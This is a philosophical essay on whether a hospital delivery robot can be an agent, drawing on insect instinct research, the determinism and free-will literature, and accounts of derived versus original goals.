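Charles Darwin called comb-building by honeybees "the most wonderful of all known instincts". A comb is a double-sided sheet of hexagonal cells that stores a lot of honey using very little wax. In 2004 a group of researchers proposed that bees build round tubes, and that the warm wax then flows into hexagons by itself, as soap bubbles flatten where they meet.

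Honeybees must shape the walls of their comb themselves, because thermal imaging has shown that the wax never gets hot enough to form them on its own. An earlier explanation held that it did, which would have made a comb rather like the path of a rolling ball, with physics accounting for what looks like skill. Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, give this as an example of how the search for a simple explanation can mislead.

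They also describe evidence that bees partly learn to build. Researchers reared larvae in round plastic cells, away from any comb. As adults, these bees still built hexagonal cells, but the cells varied a lot in size, and some of their bases and arrangements were odd. Young bees that had access to normal comb or to experienced workers built normal comb. So bees seem to need experience to build a regular comb, though they can make hexagons without it.

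Two centuries ago, the Swiss entomologist François Huber noticed that bees avoid attaching comb to glass. They normally build down from the roof, but when he gave a hive a glass roof, they built up from the floor. When he made both the roof and the floor of glass, they built sideways from one wooden wall towards another. Huber then covered the far wall with glass while the comb was still growing towards it. The bees turned the comb 90 degrees before it reached the glass and attached it to wood. To make the bend, they built cells two or three times as wide on the outside of the curve as on the inside. Gallo and Chittka estimate that the comb still had at least 5 centimetres to go, which would have taken half a day or more.

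If Huber was right, the bees changed the comb they were building because of where it would end up. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adjustment when they test whether something is an agent. Gallo and Chittka suggest that the bees may have some idea of the finished comb. The two researchers argue that natural selection can't have prepared bees for glass, since no bee had encountered it before.

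This argument isn't conclusive. The bees' ancestors never met glass, but they may well have met smooth surfaces that wax didn't stick to, and an inherited tendency to steer comb towards a rough surface might explain both cases. That tendency wouldn't explain how the bees discovered the glass from a distance. Gallo and Chittka don't know whether the builders saw it or scouts went over and touched it, and they want someone to repeat the experiment while recording what individual bees do.

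### Keeping track of nine nests

Baerends, whose digger wasps repeated their visits up to twenty times, also found that the same species can keep track of several nests for days. A female feeds each larva in stages, and between feeds she makes a visit without food. Baerends and a collaborator replaced the nests with plaster ones so that they could count and change the caterpillars inside. What the wasp found on her visit affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and the next.

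Jeremy Field and colleagues published a larger study in 2025 of digger wasps nesting on a heath in Surrey. According to the University of Exeter, a mother can remember up to nine nests at once, although she digs them in bare sand among hundreds belonging to other females. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers fed their young in order of age. If a mother found a larva dead, she laid a new egg and moved that nest to the back of the queue.

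The university quotes Field as saying that the wasps also remember what they fed their young, but the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, describes a more limited memory. When the researchers swapped a larva's first caterpillar for a larger one, its mother waited longer before bringing more. She decided this by checking the larva again, not by remembering the size of its first meal. Mothers did remember where their nests were and whose turn it was, but they made more mistakes when they had more young or when a death changed the order.

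Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at different stages of nesting. Just before inspecting their larvae, 22 out of 25 wasps rejected the food. Just after the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 out of 25 took it. The team concluded that a wasp's response depends on what she learns inside the nest. However, a fixed rule such as "refuse food before going in and accept it afterwards" would produce the same results. Baerends's plaster nests are better evidence because he changed what the wasps found.

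A program that stored nine locations and a feeding order could do some of this too, and nobody knows how the wasps do it. But the three rules that explain forty trips into a burrow couldn't do any of it, because they store nothing.

### Is "instinct" a sound concept?

So far, "instinct" has covered a goose's fixed pulling movement, a comb that bees partly learn to build, and a wasp's care of her young, which depends on memory. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman would not have been surprised by how much these behaviors differ. In 1953 he published a famous criticism of Lorenz's theory of instinct. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* examines two of its arguments.

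The first objection to the word "instinct" is that it discourages research. Once scientists have called comb-building an instinct, they may not ask how a young bee becomes able to do it. Lorenz drew a sharp line between inherited and learned behaviour, but Lehrman argued that no behaviour develops without some influence from the environment. At each stage, the animal's current state and its environment interact to shape what it will be like at the next stage.

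Lehrman's second argument is that the word "instinct" combines properties that needn't occur together. An instinct is supposed to be something the whole species does, that evolved because it was useful, and that develops in much the same way whatever the surroundings. Someone who finds one of these properties may wrongly infer the others. For example, honeybee colonies generally build regular comb, but that doesn't show that a bee can do so without any experience of comb.

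Dhein replies that the first argument applies only to research on how behaviour develops. A scientist might instead want to know what happens in an adult toad's nerves when it shoots out its tongue, and the concept of instinct might help with that. Where a robot's behaviour came from is likewise a different question from what produces it now.

In reply to the second argument, Dhein says that scientists can use one property of an instinct to *guess* at another and then test the guess. Desert ants, for instance, measure how far they have walked both by something like counting steps and by how fast the scenery moves past. Wolf and colleagues (2018) made the two measurements disagree, and the ants often compromised between them. To explain the results, the researchers adapted Lorenz's picture of an instinct as water that builds up in a tank until a valve lets it out. Their version has two tanks,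 and the water stands for the distances in the ant's memory. The ant drains both tanks on her way home and starts searching for her nest when one is empty. The researchers could then test whether the two memories really fill and empty separately.

Instinct and learning can also work together in one action. In 1918 the American psychologist Wallace Craig divided instinctive behaviour into a restless search, which an animal can improve by learning, and a rigid act that ends the search. Two very different theories of behaviour drew on his work. Lorenz later reserved the word "instinct" for the rigid act. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, was more interested in the search and used the drive behind it to explain why rats learn.

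Dhein makes a good case that the concept of instinct is still useful, but not in the way the rolling-ball argument needs. Someone who says "it's an instinct, so there is no thought in it" infers one property directly from another. Lehrman criticised this kind of inference, and Dhein defends only a weaker kind, whose conclusion has to be tested by experiment. Fabre reasonably suspected that his wasps were following a rigid routine, but he had to move the cricket to find out, and in one colony he was wrong.

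### Instinct and programming compared

The most obvious difference between an instinct and a program is what shaped them. Engineers planned the delivery robot's pauses, but nobody planned the wasp's visits to her burrow. If Brockmann is right about why the wasp makes those visits, wasps that got prey stuck in the entrance probably left fewer offspring. A trained robot's behavior is somewhere between the planned and the unplanned.

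Instincts also change far more slowly than a robot's programming. Natural selection works over many generations, while engineers can send new software to a whole fleet of robots overnight. But wasps' instincts have been tested against steep slopes, parasites and dying larvae for a very long time, whereas the robots in the campus test ran for less than a day in total. We might therefore expect an instinct to handle more of the ordinary problems an animal meets, though that is no reason to think it involves more thought.

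Programmed and instinctive behaviour can each be rigid or flexible. Engineers can program a simple timer or a map search, and natural selection has produced a wasp that repeats a visit twenty times but also remembers several nests. Flexibility depends on which facts the animal or robot can detect or store, and whether those facts affect what it does next.

Unusual conditions can show which facts these are. Fabre thought that instincts work perfectly in nature and fail in artificial conditions, but they often fail only partly. When a colony of honeybees spent a week on the space shuttle Challenger, it built comb with cells of the normal size. On Earth, the cells slope downwards from the opening, but these didn't do so consistently, presumably because bees need gravity to tell which way is down.

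We could try something like the cricket test on the delivery robot. Suppose a prankster keeps pushing a trolley into whichever corridor the robot has just chosen. The robot would probably keep turning back, because its planner tracks where the trolley is but not who keeps moving it. A nurse would soon notice the prankster. An engineer could add a rule for pranksters, and the robot would then pass this test but might fail the next one. The robot would be just as much a product of programming after the change as before.

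The largest difference may be whose needs the behaviour serves. A digger wasp's work feeds her young, while the robot carries blood samples for a hospital and recharges so that it can carry more. But a wasp may also work for a stranger's young. Field, Accleton and Foster (2018) found in *Crozier’s Effect and the Acceptance of Intraspecific Brood Parasites* that digger wasps often fail to reject other females' offspring from their nests. Serving someone else's needs doesn't rule out thought either, because a nurse who carries blood samples also does it for the hospital and its patients, and may think carefully about the best route.

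Instincts and programs may both be built in, but that doesn't show that they are mindless, as a defender of the rolling-ball argument could claim. People have built-in abilities too. Gallo and Chittka give the example of language. Healthy humans are born with a predisposition for it, and it helps with almost all the mental abilities we are proud of. A child still has to learn particular words, just as a young bee has to learn the details of comb building. If being built in ruled out thought, we would have to say that children think less because they were born ready to talk.

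## Does determinism by itself rule out agency?

A defender of the rolling-ball argument could stop asking where a robot's behaviour came from and say that robots lack agency simply because earlier conditions fix what they do. If determinism is true, the delivery robot has only one way to go when it reaches the junction. *Incompatibilists about agency* conclude that the robot can't really act, while *compatibilists about agency* think that it still might. (Philosophers use the same two words for views about free will, which most of them think demands more than agency does.)

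### Chrysippus's cylinder and Spinoza's stone

One of the oldest compatibilist arguments is about an object rolling down a hill. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, which he called an unbroken chain of causes. His critics objected that if he was right, it would be unjust to punish criminals. Gellius reports Chrysippus's reply in *Noctes Atticae* (translated in 1927). If you push a cylindrical stone down a steep slope, you start its motion, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. Similarly, fate sets events going, but what people do depends on their own wills and characters.

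In *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English, Cicero compares the push to the impression that something we see makes on the mind. We then assent to the impression or withhold our assent. Chrysippus called the impression only an "auxiliary and proximate" cause of the assent. For example, if two porters notice the same purse on a bench and one hands it in while the other keeps it, the difference comes from the porters, because both got the same push.

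Chrysippus's cylinder behaves much like Minsky's ball, but Chrysippus drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. He was right that something can have outside causes and still contribute to what happens. But this can't be enough for agency, because the cylinder contributes its shape and nobody thinks it acts. The cylinder also didn't choose its shape. According to Gellius, Chrysippus accepted that fate is also responsible for bad people's bad characters, and Cicero thought Chrysippus never resolved the difficulty.

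According to what ancient writers called the idle argument, if fate has settled that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Chrysippus replied that fate may have settled both that you will call the doctor and that you will recover because of it. The same mistake is easy to make about the robot. Even if the past made it inevitable that the robot would take the side passage, its search of its map was one of the causes, so it doesn't follow that the robot would have gone that way without searching.

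In a letter of 1674, Baruch Spinoza imagined a moving stone that could think and was aware of trying to keep moving. Knowing nothing of the push that had started it, the stone would believe that it was completely free and kept going only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought that people make the same mistake when they believe they are free, since they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them. He gave the example of a drunk man who thinks he is speaking freely and later wishes he had kept quiet.

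The stone is a good reason not to trust our feeling of freedom. It is weaker evidence about agency, because its thoughts don't affect where it goes. If it began to want to stop, it would keep moving anyway. Our desires do seem to affect what we do. A thirsty child who stops wanting milk stops reaching for the cup, even if earlier causes fixed when she would stop wanting it. The delivery robot is more like the child than the stone in this respect, because changing its stored destination changes its route.

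### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists can reply that even if our desires make a difference, determinism implies that we had no choice about them. Cicero reports an early version of this reply by Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy. Carneades argued that if everything has earlier causes that make it necessary, nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate.

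The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known modern version, the *consequence argument*, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Suppose a nurse raises her hand at noon. Let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L the laws of nature, and R the statement that she raises her hand. N(x) means that x is true and nobody has ever had any choice about it.

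1. If determinism is true, P and L together logically imply R.
2. Nobody has a choice about what follows by logic, so N(if P, then if L, then R).
3. Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so N(P).
4. Therefore N(if L, then R).
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature, so N(L).
6. Therefore N(R).

Steps 4 and 6 depend on a transfer principle: if nobody has a choice about x, and nobody has a choice about whether y is true if x is, then nobody has a choice about y. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this principle, although it sounds obvious. Suppose I could toss a coin but don't. It doesn't land heads, and I had no choice about that, because I can't make a coin land heads. For the same reason, I had no choice about the coin not landing tails. If we apply the principle twice, as van Inwagen does, it follows that I had no choice about the coin landing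 neither heads nor tails. But I did have a choice about that, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by changing the definition of N.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, raised a different objection in 1981. If determinism is true and the nurse keeps her hand down, she would have raised it only if the past or the laws of nature had been slightly different. Van Inwagen takes this to show that she couldn't have raised it, since nobody can break a law of nature. Lewis agreed that she can't do anything that would itself break a law or cause one to be broken. But he thought she was still able to raise her hand, and that if she had, some law would have been broken slightly earlier. Many incompatibilists find this kind of ability too strange to be worth having, and the dispute is still open.

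The argument works equally well if we replace R with "the robot takes the side passage". But its conclusion is only that nobody had a choice about what happened. To show that neither the nurse nor the robot *acted*, we need the further claim that acting requires a choice of this kind.

### Steward's cat

Helen Steward, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, defends that further claim. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she borrows a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a *one-way power* to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it can't do anything else. Steward can raise her arm now or leave it where it is, which is a *two-way power*. In her view, only things with two-way powers are agents.

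Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, calls her position agency incompatibilism. Its core is a short argument:

1. When something acts, it settles, at the time of acting, how parts of its body will move.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled how everything will move.
3. So if determinism is true, nothing acts.

Most incompatibilists are concerned with people's free will or moral responsibility. Steward's view also covers many animals. She thinks this makes it easier to fit with evolution, because human beings are no longer the one exception to a mechanical world. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can still take one route or another, go a little faster or slower, and crouch here or there. The cat acts because some details of its movements remain open until it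 makes them. Similarly, a parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but can still choose the front door or the back.

Steward uses these details to answer a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. A neurosurgeon called Cosser, who also wants Ridley dead, has put a device in Gunnar's brain that will give him an irresistible desire to shoot if his resolve weakens. His resolve never weakens, so the device stays off and Gunnar shoots Ridley. Gunnar seems to have acted, and to be responsible, although he couldn't have avoided shooting Ridley. Steward replies that Gunnar could have avoided *acting*. If Cosser had switched the device on, the shooting would have been Cosser's action and not Gunnar's.

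In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) offers two kinds of psychological evidence on whether we really think of action this way. Steward describes research on how early babies distinguish agents from other objects. Seven-month-olds look longer when one object starts moving before another has touched it, but not when the two objects are people. In another experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the babies looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they had expected the shorter route.

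These experiments support the claim that we have a concept of agency very early in life, but they don't show that the concept includes a power to do otherwise. The babies seem to have expected the circle to do one particular thing, the most efficient one.

Steward also cites a more relevant study by Shaun Nichols (2004). He showed young children a person reaching into a box and touching the bottom, and a ball falling into a box when someone opened the lid. The children tended to say that the ball had to touch the bottom but the person could have done something else. This fits Steward's view well. But the children might have meant only that the person could have done something else if she had wanted to, which compatibilists accept.

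Steward thinks that vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and computers are mechanisms that don't act. The delivery robot presumably belongs with them, since it would choose the same passage given the same map, sensor readings and settings. However, she doesn't think the concept of agency excludes machines. In *Animal Agency*, she says that a flexible enough artificial system might turn out to be an agent, although she suspects that only living things can be. A single-celled paramecium probably isn't an agent if a few simple equations explain its path through the water. The same reasoning would exclude a ball in syrup, since an equation explains its path too.

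### Guidance

Steward's main opponents hold the dominant account of agency, the *causal theory of action*, which is compatible with determinism. On this theory, a movement is an action only if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way, but nobody has said exactly what "the right way" is. Donald Davidson, who held the theory, gave the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire made his hand move, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

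Steward thinks the only way to repair the causal theory is to mention the agent as the source of the movement. Frankfurt had already proposed another solution in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He thought the theory puts too much weight on what happened before a movement and too little on what happens during it. In his view, an action is a purposive movement under the agent's guidance. The climber doesn't guide his hand as it opens, so he isn't acting.

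In Frankfurt's best example, a driver lets a car coast downhill and never brakes or steers, because he is happy with its speed and direction. The car moves just as it would with nobody in it, but it is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in if something goes wrong. Determinism doesn't threaten this, because guiding the car requires that he would brake if a child ran out, and that can be true even if the past made it certain that no child would run out.

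By this standard, the ball isn't acting, because nothing in it can correct its course. If the delivery robot coasted down a ramp with its motors off, it would move much like the ball, but its software would still compare its position with the planned route and apply the brakes if the robot drifted.

However, Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it. When the light fades, a mechanism in your body widens your pupils, but you don't guide them yourself. A critic could say that everything in the robot is like this. Frankfurt didn't give a precise test, but he thought a whole spider can guide its legs, so the test can't require anything spiders lack. The circuit that keeps the robot's wheels turning at a steady speed does seem rather like the mechanism that widens your pupils. The planner is a better candidate for guidance by the whole robot, because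 it uses the sensors, the map and the destination to plan where the whole robot goes. If this isn't enough to count as guidance by the robot, the reason has to be something about the planner other than determinism, because the spider's nervous system might be deterministic too.

### Control

People who fear determinism often say that the past controls us. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett argued that this confuses control with causation. By his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A girl flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it because she can make it climb or turn when she wants. A gust of wind can also turn the plane, but doesn't control it, because the wind has no preference about where the plane goes.

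On this definition, the hill doesn't control the ball and the past doesn't control the nurse, because neither the hill nor the past wants anything or checks what is happening. Someone who had deliberately arranged the past might control the nurse. The ball doesn't control itself either. The robot's planner may control its wheels, since it can steer them left or right or stop them, depending on which will bring the robot closer to its destination. It is harder to say whether it wants to get there, but Dennett would let us say that it does if that description predicts its behaviour well.

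An incompatibilist will object that Dennett has changed the subject. The girl can make the plane climb if she wants to, but if determinism is true, the past has fixed what she will want. Dennett's definition doesn't answer this objection, but it does explain why, even in a deterministic world, a pilot whose controls work is in control of the plane and a pilot whose controls have jammed is not.

### Open options at a higher level

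Christian List accepts more of the incompatibilists' case than Frankfurt or Dennett does. In a 2014 article and the book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he agrees that free will requires being able to do otherwise. But he argues that this ability can exist even if physics is deterministic, because we describe agents and particles at different levels.

For example, suppose the nurse is deciding between the stairs and the lift, and her body and surroundings could be in any of four exact physical states, a, b, c or d. The laws of physics lead from a and b to her taking the stairs, and from c and d to her taking the lift, so each state has only one possible future. But in all four states, she wants to get to the third floor and knows that both ways are open. This description of her as an agent is compatible with either future. List says that when we ask what she can do, we are asking about the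 agent, so the two futures at that level are the relevant ones.

The obvious objection is that the nurse is in only one exact state, say b, so she has a second option only because we have left out some facts. List replies that this mixes two levels. If psychology explains people best in terms of their beliefs, desires and options, these are as real as anything else in our best theories. Philip Ball makes a similar point in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, though he doesn't discuss determinism in this way. He argues agency is real although it arises from molecules, just as melting is real although it consists of changes in the bonds between them. This is a good reason to think higher-level things exist. But ice has to melt at a high enough temperature, so the reality of a higher level doesn't guarantee that any options are open there.

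"It is balanced on top of a ridge" is true of many exact physical states of the ball. Some lead to it rolling left and others to it rolling right, so at this level of description the ball has two possible futures too. List can say that these aren't *options*, because no good theory of balls describes them as choosing. But then it is the account of what an agent is that excludes the ball, and the levels only explain how an agent could have options in a deterministic world.

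The robot is a harder case because its software is a level between physics and psychology. Given a map, position and destination, the software normally produces one route, so the robot's options are closed at that level too. They are open only if we describe the robot more loosely, as wanting to reach the laboratory and believing that the corridor is blocked. An engineer who can read the code can predict the robot's route better than this description allows. That seems to count against the robot, but neuroscientists may one day have a theory of the brain that predicts what the nurse will do better than psychology does. If that would not close her options, it is hard to see why the engineer's knowledge closes the robot's.

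### Why random numbers don't help

If the problem is that the robot can do only one thing, engineers could try to fix it by having the software pick routes at random. Most programs get "random" numbers from a formula. For example, the robot might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. It would then go left if the result is below 8 and right otherwise. Starting from 7, it gets 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5, so it goes left twice, right three times and then left. Someone in the corridor would see no pattern, but anyone who knows the formula and the starting number can predict every turn.

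If the robot chose its route using undetermined physical noise, its behavior would no longer be strictly repeatable, but it wouldn't have any more control. Suppose the side passage takes 40 seconds and the long way round takes 70. A robot that always takes the faster route needs 40 seconds, while one that picks randomly with equal odds needs 55 on average. If the two routes are equally fast, choosing randomly doesn't slow the robot down, but it doesn't help it reach its destination either.

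Randomness is sometimes useful. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor and follow the same rule may keep stepping to the same side. If each chooses a side at random, they have an even chance of passing on each attempt, and a seven in eight chance of passing within three. A deterministic formula that produces random-looking numbers would work just as well, provided that the robots started it from different numbers. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett similarly argues that drawing a lottery's winning number before selling the tickets is just as fair as drawing it afterwards, as long as nobody knows the result.

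Philosophers have long known that chance is a poor source of control. Epicurus, who lived shortly before Chrysippus, said that atoms occasionally swerve for no reason, and he hoped this would make room for voluntary action. Cicero asked what could make an atom swerve, and whether the atoms drew lots to decide which would swerve. He thought nobody had done more to support fate than Epicurus, who admitted he could resist it only by inventing the swerve.

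Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give a modern reason for doubting that chance is what agents need. In their account, an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out what different actions would lead to, and reliably do whatever comes out best. Someone deciding whether to walk to work might think there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, and give getting wet a value of −10 and exercise a value of 5. Walking is then worth

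0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

so taking the bus is better if it is worth more than −3. Adlam and colleagues say that an agent could make this choice deterministically or with some randomness, but that an entirely random choice would be useless to it. The ball fails all three of their conditions, while the delivery robot seems to meet at least a simple version of each, since it compares routes on a map and takes the cheapest.

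They also argue that agency needs a good deal of non-quantum machinery. To compare two actions, an agent has to try each on its own copy of the model, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. This result applies only to systems that stay entirely quantum, so it doesn't rule out a brain that deliberates by non-quantum means, where a quantum event then settles the choice. Robert Kane proposed that something like this happens when we are torn between two choices. But Adlam and colleagues find his account of the physical process vague, and it also faces the *problem of luck*: if nothing about us determines which way the event goes, our choice seems to be a matter of luck.

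The same problem arises for Steward's cat. Imagine two identical cats in identical gardens, until one goes left round a bush and the other goes right. By hypothesis, nothing in either cat's past, brain or desires explains the difference. Steward would say that each cat settled the matter itself, and that a whole animal can affect its own parts in a way that doesn't reduce to some of the parts affecting others. To make this plausible, she points out that even a simple action requires many things to happen together. To type a sentence, she has to sit upright, watch the screen, think of the words, and move eight fingers at the right times. This can't be a coincidence, so she thinks something at a higher level must be coordinating it.

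This is a reasonable argument for considering the animal as a whole. But it doesn't show that the animal's choices are undetermined, because a coordinating system could be deterministic. The delivery robot's sensors, maps and wheels also need to work together, and its behaviour tree coordinates them by following fixed steps.

### Martela and the Minecraft player

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, has applied List's account to machines. In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, he argues that some agents built from language models have *functional free will*. He says we should attribute this kind of free will to a system if we can't understand or predict its behaviour without supposing that it has goals, faces real alternatives, and controls its actions through its intentions. He doesn't claim that these systems are conscious, or that their intentions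 interrupt physical chains of cause and effect.

One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, a 2023 program that uses the language model GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, such as making a better pickaxe, and writes short programs to carry them out. It corrects the programs that fail and saves the ones that work for later use. His other example is an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik. He thinks the only workable explanation of what either does is that it has goals and chooses between ways of achieving them.

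An incompatibilist can object that Voyager *considers* alternatives without being able to *take* more than one of them. A chess program may compare twenty moves and still be certain to play the one with the highest score. Voyager's developers set GPT-4 to choose the most probable next word almost everywhere, and allowed a little randomness only when proposing new tasks. So most of its apparent choices about how to carry out a task come from a procedure meant to give the same answer each time. If alternatives have to be open in Steward's sense, Voyager doesn't have them, however useful it is to talk as if it did.

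Martela can fairly reply that he never claimed otherwise, since he distinguishes functional free will from the physical kind. This makes his conclusion more modest than the term "free will" suggests. He gives a good reason to treat Voyager as pursuing goals, which is a problem for the rolling-ball argument. He doesn't try to change incompatibilists' minds about determinism, and he gives them no reason to do so.

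### The same standard for people

If determinism rules out agency, it does so for humans and animals as well as robots. Steward accepts this, arguing that a deterministic world would contain no agents at all. Someone who uses her premise to defend the rolling-ball argument therefore can't conclude that robots only seem to act whereas people really do.

If determinism is true, it applies to people as much as to robots. It may seem to be a special problem for robots only because we can test it in them. An engineer can save the delivery robot's map and sensor readings, run the software again, and watch it choose the same passage. Nobody can return a nurse to exactly the state she was in at noon, but determinism implies that if we could, she would do the same thing again.

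Even if determinism is false, chance alone wouldn't give people an agency that robots must lack. Engineers design chips so that small random disturbances don't change the results, whereas brain cells are noisy, and some of that noise might be truly undetermined. If so, people would have open futures that most robots lack. But adding a source of physical noise to a robot would remove that difference without bringing the robot any closer to acting. The incompatibilist must therefore show that people have a further power to settle what chance leaves open, and explain why a machine couldn't have it too.

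Steward seems surer that we act than that action requires an open future. She doesn't expect physicists to prove determinism, because she doubts that physics fixes everything that happens in biology, psychology and economics. But if they did prove it beyond doubt, she says, she would have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially undetermined. Most of us would probably do the same. We would still believe that the nurse had moved the trolley, and would conclude that moving it on purpose doesn't require an undetermined future. We could then no longer argue that the robot hadn't really gone round the trolley because its future was determined.

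## Can goals given by a designer be the robot's own?

The delivery robot goes round the trolley to get blood samples to the laboratory. But a nurse entered the destination, and engineers designed the robot to go wherever the staff send it. If the hospital switched it to carrying laundry, it would pursue that goal just as steadily. The robot has a *derived goal*, which a system has only because someone else gave it that goal or uses it for that purpose. A thirsty child's goal of getting a drink seems to be an *original goal*, which she has in her own right.

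This version of the rolling-ball argument doesn't obviously apply to people. Determinism, if true, applies to the nurse as well as the robot, but only the robot has a manufacturer. Perhaps the robot really searches for a route, but the purpose of the search is entirely the hospital's.

### Agency, autonomy and moral standing

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish three kinds of agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* and argue that current AI systems aren't genuine agents, largely because these systems work within objectives that people programmed in advance.

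*Basic agency* is the capacity to pursue goals while responding to the surroundings. A basic agent interacts with its environment, acts without constant outside direction, and changes its behaviour through experience. One example is a bacterium, which swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, presumably without being conscious.

*Autonomous agency* requires much more. An autonomous agent sets its own goals, has a decent range of options, and can question and change its values. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz shows why the range of options matters. A man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but he is hardly directing his own life. An autonomous agent's values must also be its own, not the result of manipulation or oppression.

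A *moral agent* is an agent that we can rightly hold responsible for what it does. On the standard view, it must be able to deliberate rationally and understand right and wrong. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but we don't think it deserves blame.

Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems lack even basic agency, for two reasons. The first is that language models rely on a fixed body of data and don't learn from events as they happen. This isn't an objection to having a designer, and it wouldn't apply to a robot that kept learning while it worked. The second is that the systems' objectives are pre-programmed. But the bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either, so either it isn't a basic agent or a pre-programmed objective isn't enough to exclude a robot. They list setting one's own goals as a requirement only for autonomous agency.

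AI systems have also been compared to people who grew up under severe oppression, because in both cases outsiders imposed the values. This comparison doesn't support the rolling-ball argument, because people with imposed values can still think and act. A woman whose family taught her that she exists only to serve her husband may have little autonomy, but she still acts and thinks about how to run the house.

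Formosa and colleagues then ask how agency relates to *moral patiency*, the standing of a being that others can wrong. Many philosophers attribute to Kant the view that moral agents and moral patients are the same beings. Most of us now think that someone who tortures a bear for fun wrongs the bear, so a moral patient needn't be a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a moral agent may not have to be a moral patient either. They imagine a future machine that isn't conscious but can identify what matters morally in a wide range of new situations, weigh it, and act on the result. This machine might be a moral agent in a limited sense, but if we can wrong only conscious beings, we couldn't wrong it. They admit that this condition needs more defence than they give it, and that it may be a problem for people who think we can wrong an ecosystem. So even if a robot's goals are its own,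 it doesn't follow that we wrong the robot when we frustrate them.

### Something at stake

The bacterium's goal might be its own because the bacterium will die if it fails, whereas the delivery robot has nothing comparable to lose. This biological version of the objection gives a better reason than the robot's programming to think that a bacterium might have its own goals and a robot might not.

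In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give three conditions for being an agent. The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings without relying on an observer to decide where it ends. The second is interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. The third is normativity. The system acts according to its own norms, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard and not just by ours. They apply these conditions to five cases.

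| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers concern only the interaction in question. A kitten that walks over to its mother would presumably be an agent.

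Barandiaran and colleagues express the second condition with three equations, which in a slightly simplified notation are

dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system changes p, a part of Q. For example, a woman who dives off a cliff drops in almost the same way as a woman who falls off it, but the diver used her legs to change her situation from standing on rock to falling through air. The first two equations are enough to describe a ball that someone pushes off the cliff.

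The delivery robot may well meet the second condition, since it can start its motors, stop them, and change direction. It has more trouble with the other two. We count its wheels and sensors as one thing because engineers bolted them together and the hospital finds the whole useful. If it arrives late, it has failed by the hospital's standard. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function someone else fixed isn't a good model of an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Barandiaran and a co-author have since applied the three conditions to current language models and concluded that the models aren't agents either.

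A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, and it usually falls apart if it stops for long. Someone might say the robot also looks after itself, because it drives to its charger when the battery runs low, but if it runs out of power, the hospital can leave it in a cupboard for a year and then recharge it. The difference isn't perfectly sharp, because some bacteria can turn into spores that survive for years while doing almost nothing, though a spore isn't pursuing anything during that time.

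This account doesn't rule out machines. A bacterium's metabolism is the clearest example, but Barandiaran and colleagues say that neither life nor metabolism is necessary. Suppose that engineers built a robot that constantly wore out, made its own replacement parts, and could get the materials only by carrying blood samples for a hospital. It would depend on this work to keep going, much as a porter depends on a job for a living, so it would have something to lose even though its makers had planned all this. On this view, the present robot lacks a way of sustaining itself, which is a fact about what it does now rather than about who made it.

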